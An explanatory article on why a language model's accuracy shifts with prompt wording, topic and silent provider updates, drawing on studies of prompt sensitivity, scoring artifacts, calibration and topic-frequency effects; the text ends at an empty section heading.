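# Why a language model's reliability shifts with wording, topic and updates

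## What it means to call a language model reliable

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. When a person types a question, the program produces a likely continuation, which is usually an answer. Many of the answers are right, but the wrong ones tend to read just like the right ones. When people ask whether a model is reliable, they roughly mean how often its answers are right. One test can't settle that, as it more or less can for a kitchen scale, because the figure depends on the wording of the question, its topic and the version of the program that answers it. The company that runs the program can also change the version without changing the name users see.

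### How a model produces an answer

The text that goes into the model is the prompt. Software cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes a score for every token that could come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts over, until the answer is complete. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out the formula, which has one adjustable number in it, the temperature T. If token i has the score zᵢ, the chance of drawing it is

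P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the model's vocabulary.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and only two tokens are possible: "Canberra", with a score of 2, and "Sydney", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "Canberra" about 73% of the time. Halving the temperature raises that to 88%, and doubling it lowers it to 62%. An unchanged model can therefore answer the same question correctly now and wrongly a minute later. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token, although the servers still cause small differences between runs.

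A provider or developer usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's question. These might tell the model to discuss only mortgages and to keep its answers short. OpenAI calls such instructions developer messages and ranks them above whatever the user types. It compares them to a function in a programming language, and the user's messages to the arguments, or inputs, given to that function.

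A chat product is different from the model inside it. The product combines a model with a system prompt, tools such as web search, and settings chosen by the provider. A developer can instead reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another, and choose the instructions and many of the settings. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company puts a system prompt at the start of every conversation in its Claude apps and revises it periodically, but the revisions do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, while chats with web search turned on use other, unpublished versions. A researcher who measures Claude's accuracy through the API is therefore testing a system similar, but not identical, to the one people use in the app.

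### Reliability as a share of correct answers

A language model's reliability is the share of its answers that are correct over a stated range of questions, wordings and dates. The range is easy to leave out in conversation, but "this model is 90% reliable" doesn't have a definite meaning without it, just as "the temperature in Canada is four degrees" doesn't without a place and a day.

Let R(w, k, t) be the probability that the model correctly answers a question on topic k, in wording w, at time t. The figures below are invented and describe one model on one day.

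| | Careful wording | Hurried wording |
|---|---|---|
| History questions | 95% | 90% |
| Tax questions | 75% | 60% |

Researchers usually measure a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. If a benchmark draws equally on all four cells of this table, the model's expected score is 80%, which is not its accuracy in any of them. In general the expected score is

S = Σ q(w, k) · R(w, k, t₀)

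where q(w, k) is the share of the benchmark's questions that have wording w and topic k, and t₀ is the day of the test. The score is one average over R, with weights that the benchmark's designers chose. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) builds the same distinction into its definitions, with an acceptability rate for each single query and an aggregate accuracy over a whole distribution of queries.

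A user's mix of topics and wordings rarely matches the benchmark's. Someone who asks only tax questions, and types them in a hurry, might get correct answers 60% of the time from a model with a published score of 80%, even if that score is accurate.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that benchmarks for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps) typically report a single accuracy number from one run in a fixed environment. This number cannot show whether the agent would succeed at the same task tomorrow, or if a user rephrased the request.

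### Four sources of variation

Two answers from "the same" model can differ in quality for four reasons.

One is chance in sampling, as in the Canberra example. R is a probability and each answer is one draw, so three wrong answers in a row will occasionally occur even in a cell where R is 90%.

Reliability also depends on wording. Changing the prompt changes the scores that the model computes, even when the meaning stays the same. OpenAI warns developers that a single extra space or hidden character can lead to a different output. A model can also be much better at one subject than at another. Heterogeneity means differences in accuracy across wordings or topics at one moment, with the system unchanged. In the table, it is the spread between 60% and 95%.

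The fourth source is the model's version. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date or version number in its name. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a new snapshot without changing the name. Their names can look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot, but "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. OpenAI's "chat-latest" is also an alias. OpenAI pointed it at new snapshots on May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026, according to the company's *Changelog*, and recommends other models to developers who are building products.

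"Version" also has to cover more than the model itself. A deployed system includes the system prompt, safety filters and a router that decides which model handles a request. A provider can change any of these while the model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID but adds that changes to the rest of the system occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. So t in R(w, k, t) stands for everything on the provider's side at that moment.

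Providers announce some of these changes. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026, it kept the name but listed the change and its date in the release notes. A silent update is one that affects behaviour and that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and a date. The term comes from *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), which examined what providers disclose. Of the seven providers it scored that run both an API and a chatbot, none disclosed which dated snapshot was serving the chatbot, so a person using one of those chatbots cannot determine t from what the provider publishes.

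Abraham and Bucknall point out that setting the temperature to zero, which developers sometimes treat as a way to keep a model from changing, can reduce randomness within one snapshot but does not keep that snapshot in service.

Of the four sources of variation, only a change of version makes the system non-stationary, meaning that its statistical properties change over time and old data may no longer describe it. A model that the provider never updates still gives different answers on different draws, does worse with some wordings and is less accurate on tax law than on history, but its accuracy for each wording and topic will be the same next year.

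If a frozen model is asked who the prime minister is, its answer will eventually go from right to wrong because an election has put someone new in office. It is simplest to count this under topic, because "who is prime minister in 2026" and "who is prime minister in 2028" are different questions, even if both are asked in the same words.

A frozen model can still seem to change a good deal when a user's questions change. For example, a user might ask nine history questions for every tax question in January and word them all carefully. Based on the table, the expected accuracy is 93%. In April the same user is doing a tax return, so seven in ten questions are about tax, and all of them are hurried. The expected accuracy falls 24 points to 69%, and the user may well conclude that the company has made the model worse.

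A benchmark score can also stay the same while accuracy changes for users. Suppose the provider releases a new version that is 85% accurate on careful history questions and 80% on hurried ones, and 85% and 70% accurate on the same two kinds of tax question. The benchmark score is still 80%, but accuracy has fallen 10 points for every user who asks about history and risen 10 points for every user who asks about tax.

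How a user should respond to a change in a model's reliability depends on the cause. If only the mix of questions has changed, the user's old records are still useful, provided they show what each question was about. If the provider has replaced the model, those records describe a model the user is no longer using.

### When past answers are a guide to the next one

Learning from a track record relies on the assumption of exchangeability. This means that the order of the cases carries no information, so past and future cases can stand in for one another.

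The textbook picture is an urn. It holds white balls for correct answers and black balls for wrong ones, in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back, shakes the urn and draws again. After fifty draws, forty-five have been white. It makes no difference whether the five black balls came at the start, at the end or scattered in between, because every ordering of the same colours was equally likely. The total is all that matters, and it supports a guess of about 90% for the next draw. (The draws are not independent from the point of view of someone who doesn't know the proportion, since each white ball is a reason to expect more white balls. Exchangeability asks for less than independence.)

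If someone swaps the urn's contents after the thirtieth draw without telling anyone, the order of the draws starts to matter. Only the last twenty are evidence about the next draw, because the first thirty came from the old contents. An unannounced update to a language model has the same effect, since results collected before it are evidence about the earlier version.

A record can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the urns. Suppose one urn holds mostly white balls and another holds many more black ones, and a person drifts from the first to the second without noting which urn each ball came from. The contents of both urns stay fixed, but the combined record is a poor guide to the next draw. The user with the tax return is in this situation. It is easy to fix, because keeping a separate record for each urn restores exchangeability. If an urn has been swapped, however, more records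 of its old contents don't help.

Formal guarantees rest on the same assumption. A black-box certification method calculates a "reliability level" for an AI system from a small set of test questions, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. The technique is valid only if later questions are exchangeable with the ones in that set. The philosopher P. D. Magnus questions whether a chatbot's past answers ever stand in this relation to its next one.

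### Consistency and calibration

People also use "reliable" for useful properties other than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues, borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and they design their twelve measures to be independent of raw accuracy. By their definition, a fairly weak system can be highly reliable if it behaves steadily and fails where people expect it to. The same system might score badly if reliability were defined more narrowly as the share of answers that are correct.

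Consistency means giving the same answer each time a task is repeated. Rabanser and colleagues measure a version of it by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task's consistency is (2p − 1)². A task the model completes half the time scores 0, and one it completes four times in five scores 0.36. A task it always completes scores 1, and so does one it always fails. Those equal scores are right, because a model that gives the same wrong answer on every run is perfectly consistent.

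Lowering a language model's temperature makes its answers more consistent, but it can also make them less accurate. If the scores in the earlier example are reversed, so that "Sydney" has 2 and "Canberra" has 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of wrong answers from 73% to 88%, and at zero the model is wrong every time. OpenAI's advice that developers use a temperature of zero for consistent, repeatable results is sound, but the setting doesn't ensure that those results are correct. A user who asks a question twice and gets the same reply has learned that the model favours that reply, which is weaker evidence that the reply is correct than it may seem.

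Models are not especially consistent, even when they repeat the same task. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each one five times on every task in two benchmarks, one for customer service and one for general research. Consistency of outcome was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base. Agent tasks also leave more room for runs to diverge than a single factual question does.

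A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives 80% confidence on each of fifty questions and gets forty right, it is calibrated on those questions. If it gets thirty right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The standard measure groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models.

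A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Picking out the likely failures requires what Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination, which means higher confidence on successes than on failures. The recent models had generally improved at discrimination in the customer-service tasks but not in the research tasks, where some of the newest had got worse.

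Calibration, like accuracy, is an average over questions. Suppose the model in the table gives every answer a confidence of 80%. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly over the whole benchmark, but it is underconfident by 15 points on carefully worded history questions and overconfident by 20 points on hurriedly worded tax questions.

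## How the wording of a question changes the accuracy of the answer

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's accuracy when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. In the invented table of history and tax questions, accuracy differed by up to 15 points between careful and hurried wording. Real measurements range from 0 to 76 points. Models differ in their sensitivity, but much of the variation in results comes from what researchers changed in the prompt and how they marked the answers.

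### One meaning, two inputs

The design of a language model doesn't guarantee the same answer to two questions with the same meaning. The model scores possible next tokens based on every token before them, including punctuation and spaces. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" are different strings of tokens, so they lead to different scores. The system prompt is also part of the string, so a provider that rewords it changes the input for every user.

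Rewording a question should reduce accuracy most when two answers have nearly equal scores. In the earlier example, "Canberra" had a score of 2 and "Sydney" a score of 1, and the model answered correctly 73% of the time. Suppose the second wording gives them scores of 1.4 and 1.6. The chance of a correct answer falls to 45%, and at a temperature of zero the model goes from always right to always wrong. If "Canberra" had started five points ahead instead of one, the same shift would have lowered its chance from 99% to 98%, and few users would have noticed.

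People's wording also varies for reasons unrelated to their question. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, point out that in human writing, small differences in tone and word choice go along with differences in the writer, such as mood and personality. A model trained to continue such text can learn these correlations. It might answer a misspelled question about a rash differently only because misspelled questions got different replies in its training text.

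### How far the output can move

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use calculus to explain why the effect can be large. They treat the model as a function. Its input is a hidden state, the long list of numbers into which a layer of the model converts the prompt. Its output is the log probability (the logarithm of the probability) of one particular next token, usually the correct answer. Call the hidden states of two equivalent prompts h₀ and h₁, and the token y. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve near some point with a straight line, gives

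log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

where g is the gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast the log probability changes as each number in h₀ changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this product cannot exceed the lengths of the two lists multiplied together. So, approximately,

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

In the Canberra example, the left-hand side is about 0.5. If the right-hand side were close to zero, rewording could hardly change the probability of the correct answer.

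Liu and Chu calculated the bound at each layer. The language models moved equivalent prompts further apart, whereas the image classifier that Liu and Chu used for comparison moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its stages. In a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the distance between two equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. When Liu and Chu made the two hidden states identical at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to the rewording, which suggests that the distance contributes to this sensitivity.

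They also used the distance to compare kinds of rewording. On open-ended instructions, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, while synonyms moved it least. A typing error breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, whereas a paraphrase leaves most of the tokens unchanged. On multiple-choice questions, reordering the words in the instructions moved the hidden state more than replacing one of them.

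This account leaves much unexplained. A high upper bound allows a large change in the output but doesn't guarantee one, since most of the difference between two hidden states may not affect the answer. The derivation also assumes that h₀ and h₁ are close together, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the model drives them apart. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled every list there to a length of one, which limits the distance between any two to 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling.

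The bound also doesn't show which of two wordings will do better. Liu and Chu acknowledge that they use only a linear approximation and consider only the next token, while a chatbot's answer may run to hundreds of tokens. Their 11 models have at most 4 billion parameters each, which is very small by commercial standards.

In nearly all the models tested, the template around a question explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. These score changes don't necessarily change the answer, because a template that raised the scores of options A, B, C and D equally would leave the answer the same.

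### Early measurements

The largest published effects come from models that are several years old. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis on training for robustness, summarises three of the best-known studies, all from 2024.

Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a method that changes only a prompt's formatting, such as its capitalization, spacing and separators, and reports the gap between the best and worst scores. The largest gap they found was 76 percentage points of accuracy, though a typical format change has a much smaller effect. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions instead. They collected more than 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking, so a developer's choice of top model might depend on the phrasing used to test them.

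Cao and colleagues measured how badly a model does with its worst prompt. For the chat version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the worst prompt scored 9.38%, 45 points below the best. This model scored better on average than the version with 7 billion parameters, but its scores varied more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.156 compared with 0.133.

### Separators, medical questions and model judges

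Many benchmarks show the model a few solved questions before the real one, separated by a character the tester chooses, such as a line break or a comma. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators and kept the rest of the prompt the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from history to mathematics, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers could put any of these three models in first place by choosing the separator. The larger Llama 3.1 70B still had a gap of 16 points.

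OpenAI's GPT-4o did worst, scoring 79% when an "@" separated the examples and 33% when a question mark did. Its average over the 30 characters was 69%, with a standard deviation of 9 points, so the question mark was an outlier and most separators gave fairly similar scores. The effect also varied more across benchmarks than the paper's title suggests. With the same 30 characters, the gaps were only 2 to 10 points for the four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but 40 points for Llama 3.1 70B on a test of common sense.

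Su and colleagues studied what the separator does inside the model, using a task in which the model has to find a word in a list and return its partner. Llama 3.1 8B scored from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator. The model's attention to the correct entry was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces, where attention is the weight it puts on each earlier token. So at least on this task, the separator seems to affect whether the model finds the correct entry.

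In medicine, the stakes are high, but the evidence that rewording changes accuracy is fairly weak. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on reworded questions from a medical exam benchmark, using 100 questions for each kind of change. Some versions replaced medical terms with synonyms and others changed the sentence structure. Scores started between roughly 87 and 99 and fell by up to 8 points.

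Alkaeed's results don't establish the paper's conclusion that small changes in phrasing can make medical models harmful. The models are old, and the scores mostly measure how closely a reply resembles a reference answer, or whether the reply is valid. Some of the substituted words also aren't synonyms. One example replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". Alkaeed also describes an earlier study by Bolton and colleagues in which GPT-4's score stayed at 0.84 even with three mistyped characters. This is some reason to doubt that Liu and Chu's result for typing errors in very small models applies to large ones.

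A different use of models, as judges of other models' answers, has produced a larger study. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took published instructions for judges, such as "Is the response understandable?", and wrote four paraphrases of each. With 12 datasets, six kinds of judgment and five models, this came to 825 combinations. They measured agreement between wordings with kappa, which corrects for chance:

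κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because two judges who each say "yes" at random to nine answers in ten will agree 82% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

With one fixed wording and almost no randomness in sampling, the models agreed with themselves at a kappa of 0.89. Across reworded instructions, their kappa fell to 0.24 according to the paper's headline figure, or 0.40 according to the averages in its main table. Both figures are far below the 0.80 that ten human annotators reached working from the reworded instructions.

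When Subasic and colleagues kept the wording fixed and raised the judges' temperature to 0.7, an ordinary setting, agreement fell to a kappa of 0.39. Chance alone can therefore cause about as much disagreement as rewording does.

The individual judgments changed much more than the totals. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the correlation between the judges' scores and the human ones differed by at most 0.02 between wordings. The effect of rewording on the ranking of the evaluated models depended on the task. When the judge rated the correctness of factual answers from 1 to 5, models changed places in 43% of comparisons between wordings, but on one set of dialogues they never did.

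### Wrong answers or rigid marking

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from scoring methods that reject correct answers because of how they are phrased. In the same way, a student who writes "the second one" gets no marks if the marking scheme accepts only "B", even though the student knew the answer.

Researchers commonly mark a model's answers in two ways. One searches the model's reply for an answer in a fixed format and counts everything else as wrong. The other, log-likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities that the model gives to each option as the next piece of text and takes the highest as the answer, without letting the model write a reply. A model that was about to write "The correct option is B" may give all four letters a tiny probability at that point, and the order of those probabilities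 may not mean much. Changing the prompt template can then reorder them even if the model would have written the same answer.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They then marked the results twice, once by the usual rules and once with another language model, which saw the correct answer and decided whether the reply meant the same thing. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper puts the range under the judge at 17 points, which is impossible with a standard deviation that small. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

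The models' rankings also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the ordinary marking software already recognises equivalent expressions, it was 0.96 with both methods.

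Other researchers have found signs of the same problem in larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) replaces the official phrasing of each answer option with the best-scoring of several paraphrases. In four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, this usually narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores on the same tests, so some of the original gap was due to how the options were phrased.

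Subasic and colleagues found that a model judge is itself sensitive to wording. This matters less here because Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer and a narrow question, and checked its marks. They repeated one of the tests with a different judge and had people grade a sample by hand. The marks from both judges and the human graders were close.

However, the hand grading supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hua and colleagues draw from it, that templates have minimal impact. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was right under every template or wrong under every template. On the other 27%, whether it was right depended on the template. For GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the share with consistent results was only 52%, perhaps because a small model is often close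 to guessing there. The figures do show that total scores hardly change, but in this sample, a user asking one question has more than a one in four chance of picking one where the template matters.

The objection doesn't affect all the earlier findings equally:

- The separator results are the most exposed. Su and colleagues used standard automatic scoring software, and a misplaced question mark is much more likely to have spoiled the format of GPT-4o's replies than to have removed half its knowledge. Without a second marking of the same replies, nobody can tell how much of the 46-point gap would remain. The same doubt hangs over FormatSpread's 76 points.
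- Changes in ranking survive in part. Under the model judge, the rank correlation among the four open models on GPQA Diamond rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so their order still depended heavily on the template.
- Alkaeed's medical results fare badly, because a score for resemblance to a reference answer also penalises a correct reply in different words.
- The judge study mostly survives. Its models had to reply with a "yes", a "no" or a number, which leaves little for a marking program to misread.

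Rigid marking is also a realistic test for some users, because many developers feed a model's reply straight into another program, which can be as strict as any marking scheme. In one of Alkaeed's examples, the instructions asked for a diagnosis under the label "answer". After the prompt's vocabulary was changed, the model still gave the correct diagnosis but labelled it "My answer is". A doctor would have understood the reply, but software searching for the original label would not have found the diagnosis.

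### Average and worst case

Hua and colleagues' totals and their hand grading measure different things. Suppose a tester asks ten questions in five wordings each. Average accuracy is the share of all fifty answers that are correct, while strict accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording. A model that always misses the same question scores 90% on both. A model that misses one question per wording, but a different one each time, also has an average accuracy of 90%, but its strict accuracy is 50% because it misses five of the ten questions at least once. Comparing its totals would show no prompt sensitivity, since it scores 90% in each wording.

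*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports these measures for several OpenAI models. Its results on one question set, in percent, were as follows.

| Model | Original wording | Average over paraphrases | Right in at least one paraphrase | Right in every paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 51.0 | 69.0 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.6 | 68.2 | 82.0 | 48.9 |
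| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 |

Paraphrasing lowered GPT-4.1's average by less than 3 points. But on 27% of the questions (85.7 minus 58.5), the model was right on some paraphrases and wrong on others. Strict accuracy is a harsh measure, since it can fall but never rise as the tester adds wordings, and some failures may be due to chance in sampling. Even so, a developer who reads only the first two columns would think that wording hardly matters.

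The same pattern appears in questions about medical images. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions changed between 8% and 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on any model's accuracy, because the answers that became correct offset those that became wrong.

No wording is best for every question, which is why average accuracy obscures so much. Sadrieh tested several models on many phrasings and found that templates were rarely the best or worst consistently. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the template and the example, and on some tasks more than 70% did. Subasic and colleagues also found no paraphrase that consistently beat the others, and they couldn't use the similarity of two paraphrases to predict whether the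 judgments would agree. Following advice on how to phrase prompts can raise average accuracy, but the user still won't know whether the next question is an exception. Asking the same question in several ways is a more direct check.

### Rewordings that change the question

All of these measurements assume that the reworded prompt means the same as the original, which is hard to ensure. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as pieces of language that carry the same meaning, possibly in different words and structures, and shows that whether two sentences meet this definition can depend heavily on context. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" mean the same thing only if the club isn't a sports club. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are close enough for most purposes, but the difference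 might matter to a vet.

Subasic and colleagues asked annotators to rate how far their rewordings were still the same task, and the average score was 76 out of 100. Some of the judges' disagreement may therefore reflect real differences in meaning, although human annotators who worked from the same wordings disagreed far less.

Other rewordings deliberately push toward a particular answer. A patient who asks whether a treatment works wants the same evidence as one who asks whether it fails, but their questions push in opposite directions. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) gave models such pairs of questions with identical documents selected by experts, and found that the positive or negative framing could change the direction of the answer. The likely cause is the pressure in the question, so a model unaffected by typing errors and synonyms might still be swayed by the framing.

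In a study by Bolton and colleagues that Alkaeed summarises, adding irrelevant sentences to a clinical question lowered the performance of Llama 2 by 20% and of Mistral by 38%, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less affected. A good model should ignore irrelevant sentences, but it should often change its answer if told that the patient is pregnant.

Kunievsky and Evans say that a model that understands what users want should give the same answer when only the phrasing changes and a different answer when the purpose changes. The first test isn't enough on its own, because a program that replied "yes" to everything would pass it. Language models have also failed the second test. According to Su and colleagues, Webson and Pavlick (2022) found that some older models performed about as well with nonsensical instructions as with sensible ones.

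### Whether newer models are steadier

To measure how well a model meets their two requirements, Kunievsky and Evans write prompts with different purposes and produce several phrasings of each by translating it through a chain of other languages and back into English. They then divide the variation in the model's responses into three shares: one due to purpose, one due to phrasing and one that remains when the prompt is fixed. These shares don't measure whether the answers are correct. Among five Llama and Gemma models, the larger ones usually had a higher share due to purpose, though the gains were often modest and varied between subjects such as health and travel. The larger models also tended to be more sensitive to phrasing. Both shares can rise at once because the third one falls.

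The table of OpenAI models gives a more direct comparison. GPT-3.5 answered 29.8% of questions correctly in every paraphrase, and this strict accuracy was 58% of its average accuracy. For GPT-4.1, strict accuracy was 79% of average accuracy. Some of this improvement probably comes from having fewer questions on which two answers nearly tie. The absolute gap between average and strict accuracy narrowed less, from 21 points to 15.

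Weak models still often change their answers when a question is reworded. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) compared four equivalent phrasings of clinical prompts about medical images. In one of its two settings, the strong models mostly gave the same answers across phrasings, while the much weaker Janus-Pro's answers agreed barely more than expected by chance (kappa of 0.046).

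There is little direct evidence about how wording affects the accuracy of the leading models of autumn 2026. *AlienBench* (2026), which rates the novelty of what models invent, tried six wordings of its main prompt. GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.8 to 6.6. These differences are large, but they come from only ten responses for each reworded prompt, and in a creative task a change in wording can legitimately change the result.

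By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable change across 262 paraphrased prompts in how often four models put protecting a particular subject first when making a decision. But an average choice rate, like the totals in Hua and colleagues' study, can stay level while individual choices change. So newer models are probably steadier in their average accuracy, but there is no good evidence yet that their individual answers no longer depend on how the user asks.

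### Training for robustness

Su and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained a finished model further) on text with randomly varied separators, but it was no less sensitive to the choice of separator afterwards. They suspect that the training text was too different from the test because it contained no solved examples for the separators to separate. Adding one line to the prompt that named the separator was much simpler and worked better. It raised average accuracy by between 1.5 and 28 points in all the models they tried it on.

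Sadrieh studied why training on many phrasings of a question is less effective than it should be. Each phrasing produces its own proposed adjustment to every parameter, and the standard method averages them. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings produced adjustments in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment. Sadrieh proposes resolving these conflicts before averaging. One version drops the smallest adjustments, finds the majority direction for each parameter, and averages only the adjustments in that direction.

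This method nearly halved the variance on individual examples, with little loss of overall accuracy, in models where the training could change every parameter. Adding more phrasings to the training data raised average accuracy the most, but it did not reliably make individual answers steadier. Methods that explicitly penalise a model for treating two phrasings differently did not reliably do so either, because their benefits tended to disappear on kinds of task that were not in the training data. Sadrieh's comparison covers only four models from two families, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial system.

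## How accuracy differs from topic to topic

A model's reliability varies by subject, even when questions are carefully worded. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark that gives credit for correct answers and for declining when appropriate, scored Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 0.72 out of 1 on common sense, 0.68 on science, 0.61 on trivia and 0.25 on medicine. Because the score also reflects whether the model declined appropriately, 0.25 doesn't mean that three-quarters of the medical answers were false. But someone who judged the model only by its science answers would have badly overestimated it on medicine.

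### Common and uncommon tasks

People's knowledge is uneven too, and a good physicist may know nothing about contract law. But their gaps are fairly easy to guess, because someone who has one skill usually has others that draw on the same knowledge. Someone who can put a list of words in alphabetical order can also put it in reverse order. Education also follows a sequence, so a cardiologist who can explain a rare heart defect almost certainly learned to measure blood pressure years earlier.

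A language model gets most of its abilities from predicting the next token in a very large collection of text. How well it learns a task depends partly on how often the task appears in that text, and two tasks that seem nearly identical to a person can appear with very different frequency.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on GPT-4 with pairs of tasks that are about equally complicated but not equally common. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse order with 32%. In C4, a large collection of web text, mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order. As a control, they also had GPT-4 sort numbers, since "ascending order" and "descending order" are about equally common. It scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order.

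Language models' results with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, are even less like a person's. GPT-4 decoded a shift of one 82% of the time and a shift of three 76% of the time, but a shift of two only 2% of the time. Shifts of one and three are among the most common in web text (Julius Caesar used three).

Frequency explains only part of the difference. A shift of 13 is the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of one or three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from C4. GPT-4 is more than three years old, so the figures help show the cause but are a poor guide to how well a current model sorts words.

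### Well-known and obscure subjects

*With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's accuracy on a fact follows the number of training documents that support it. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), models wrote at length about rivers, disasters and cars. Depending on the subject, GPT-5's factual accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 on well-known examples and from 0.50 to 0.63 on obscure ones. The smaller Llama model's accuracy varied more with how well known an example was than with its subject. It fell by 21 to 33 points between well-known and obscure examples, while its best and worst subjects were at most 19 points apart.

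*Beyond Questions* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 600 subjects, grouped by how many facts Wikidata, a public database, records about each. Recall, the share of the known facts that the model produced, rose from 34% for the least documented subjects to 47% for the most documented. Precision, the share of its statements that were correct, fell from 69% to 62%, possibly because the model makes more statements about well-documented subjects and gets some of the extra ones wrong. Recall matters more to a user who needs one particular fact, while precision matters more to someone reading a biography the model has written.

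The result also depends on how researchers define rarity. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested models on matching a name to the right Wikipedia entry. Accuracy fell more on subjects with sparse Wikidata entries and few Wikipedia editions than an analysis based on page views would suggest. A subject that few people look up may still have a lot written about it.

Some of the apparent gap may come from how the claims are checked. *LLMpedia* (2026) had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia of about a million articles and examined a random sample of 1,000. Where Wikipedia covered the subject, it supported 68.4% of the model's claims and contradicted 1.2%. Where Wikipedia didn't but the web had usable evidence, that evidence supported 57.6% and contradicted 0.6%. Support fell because more claims were impossible to check, and *LLMpedia* concludes that the problem is coverage, not hallucination (a model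 stating falsehoods as fact). This is too generous to the model. If it invents a founding date for an obscure village, there may be no page that contradicts it, so the uncheckable claims could easily contain more inventions than the rest.

### What later training rewards

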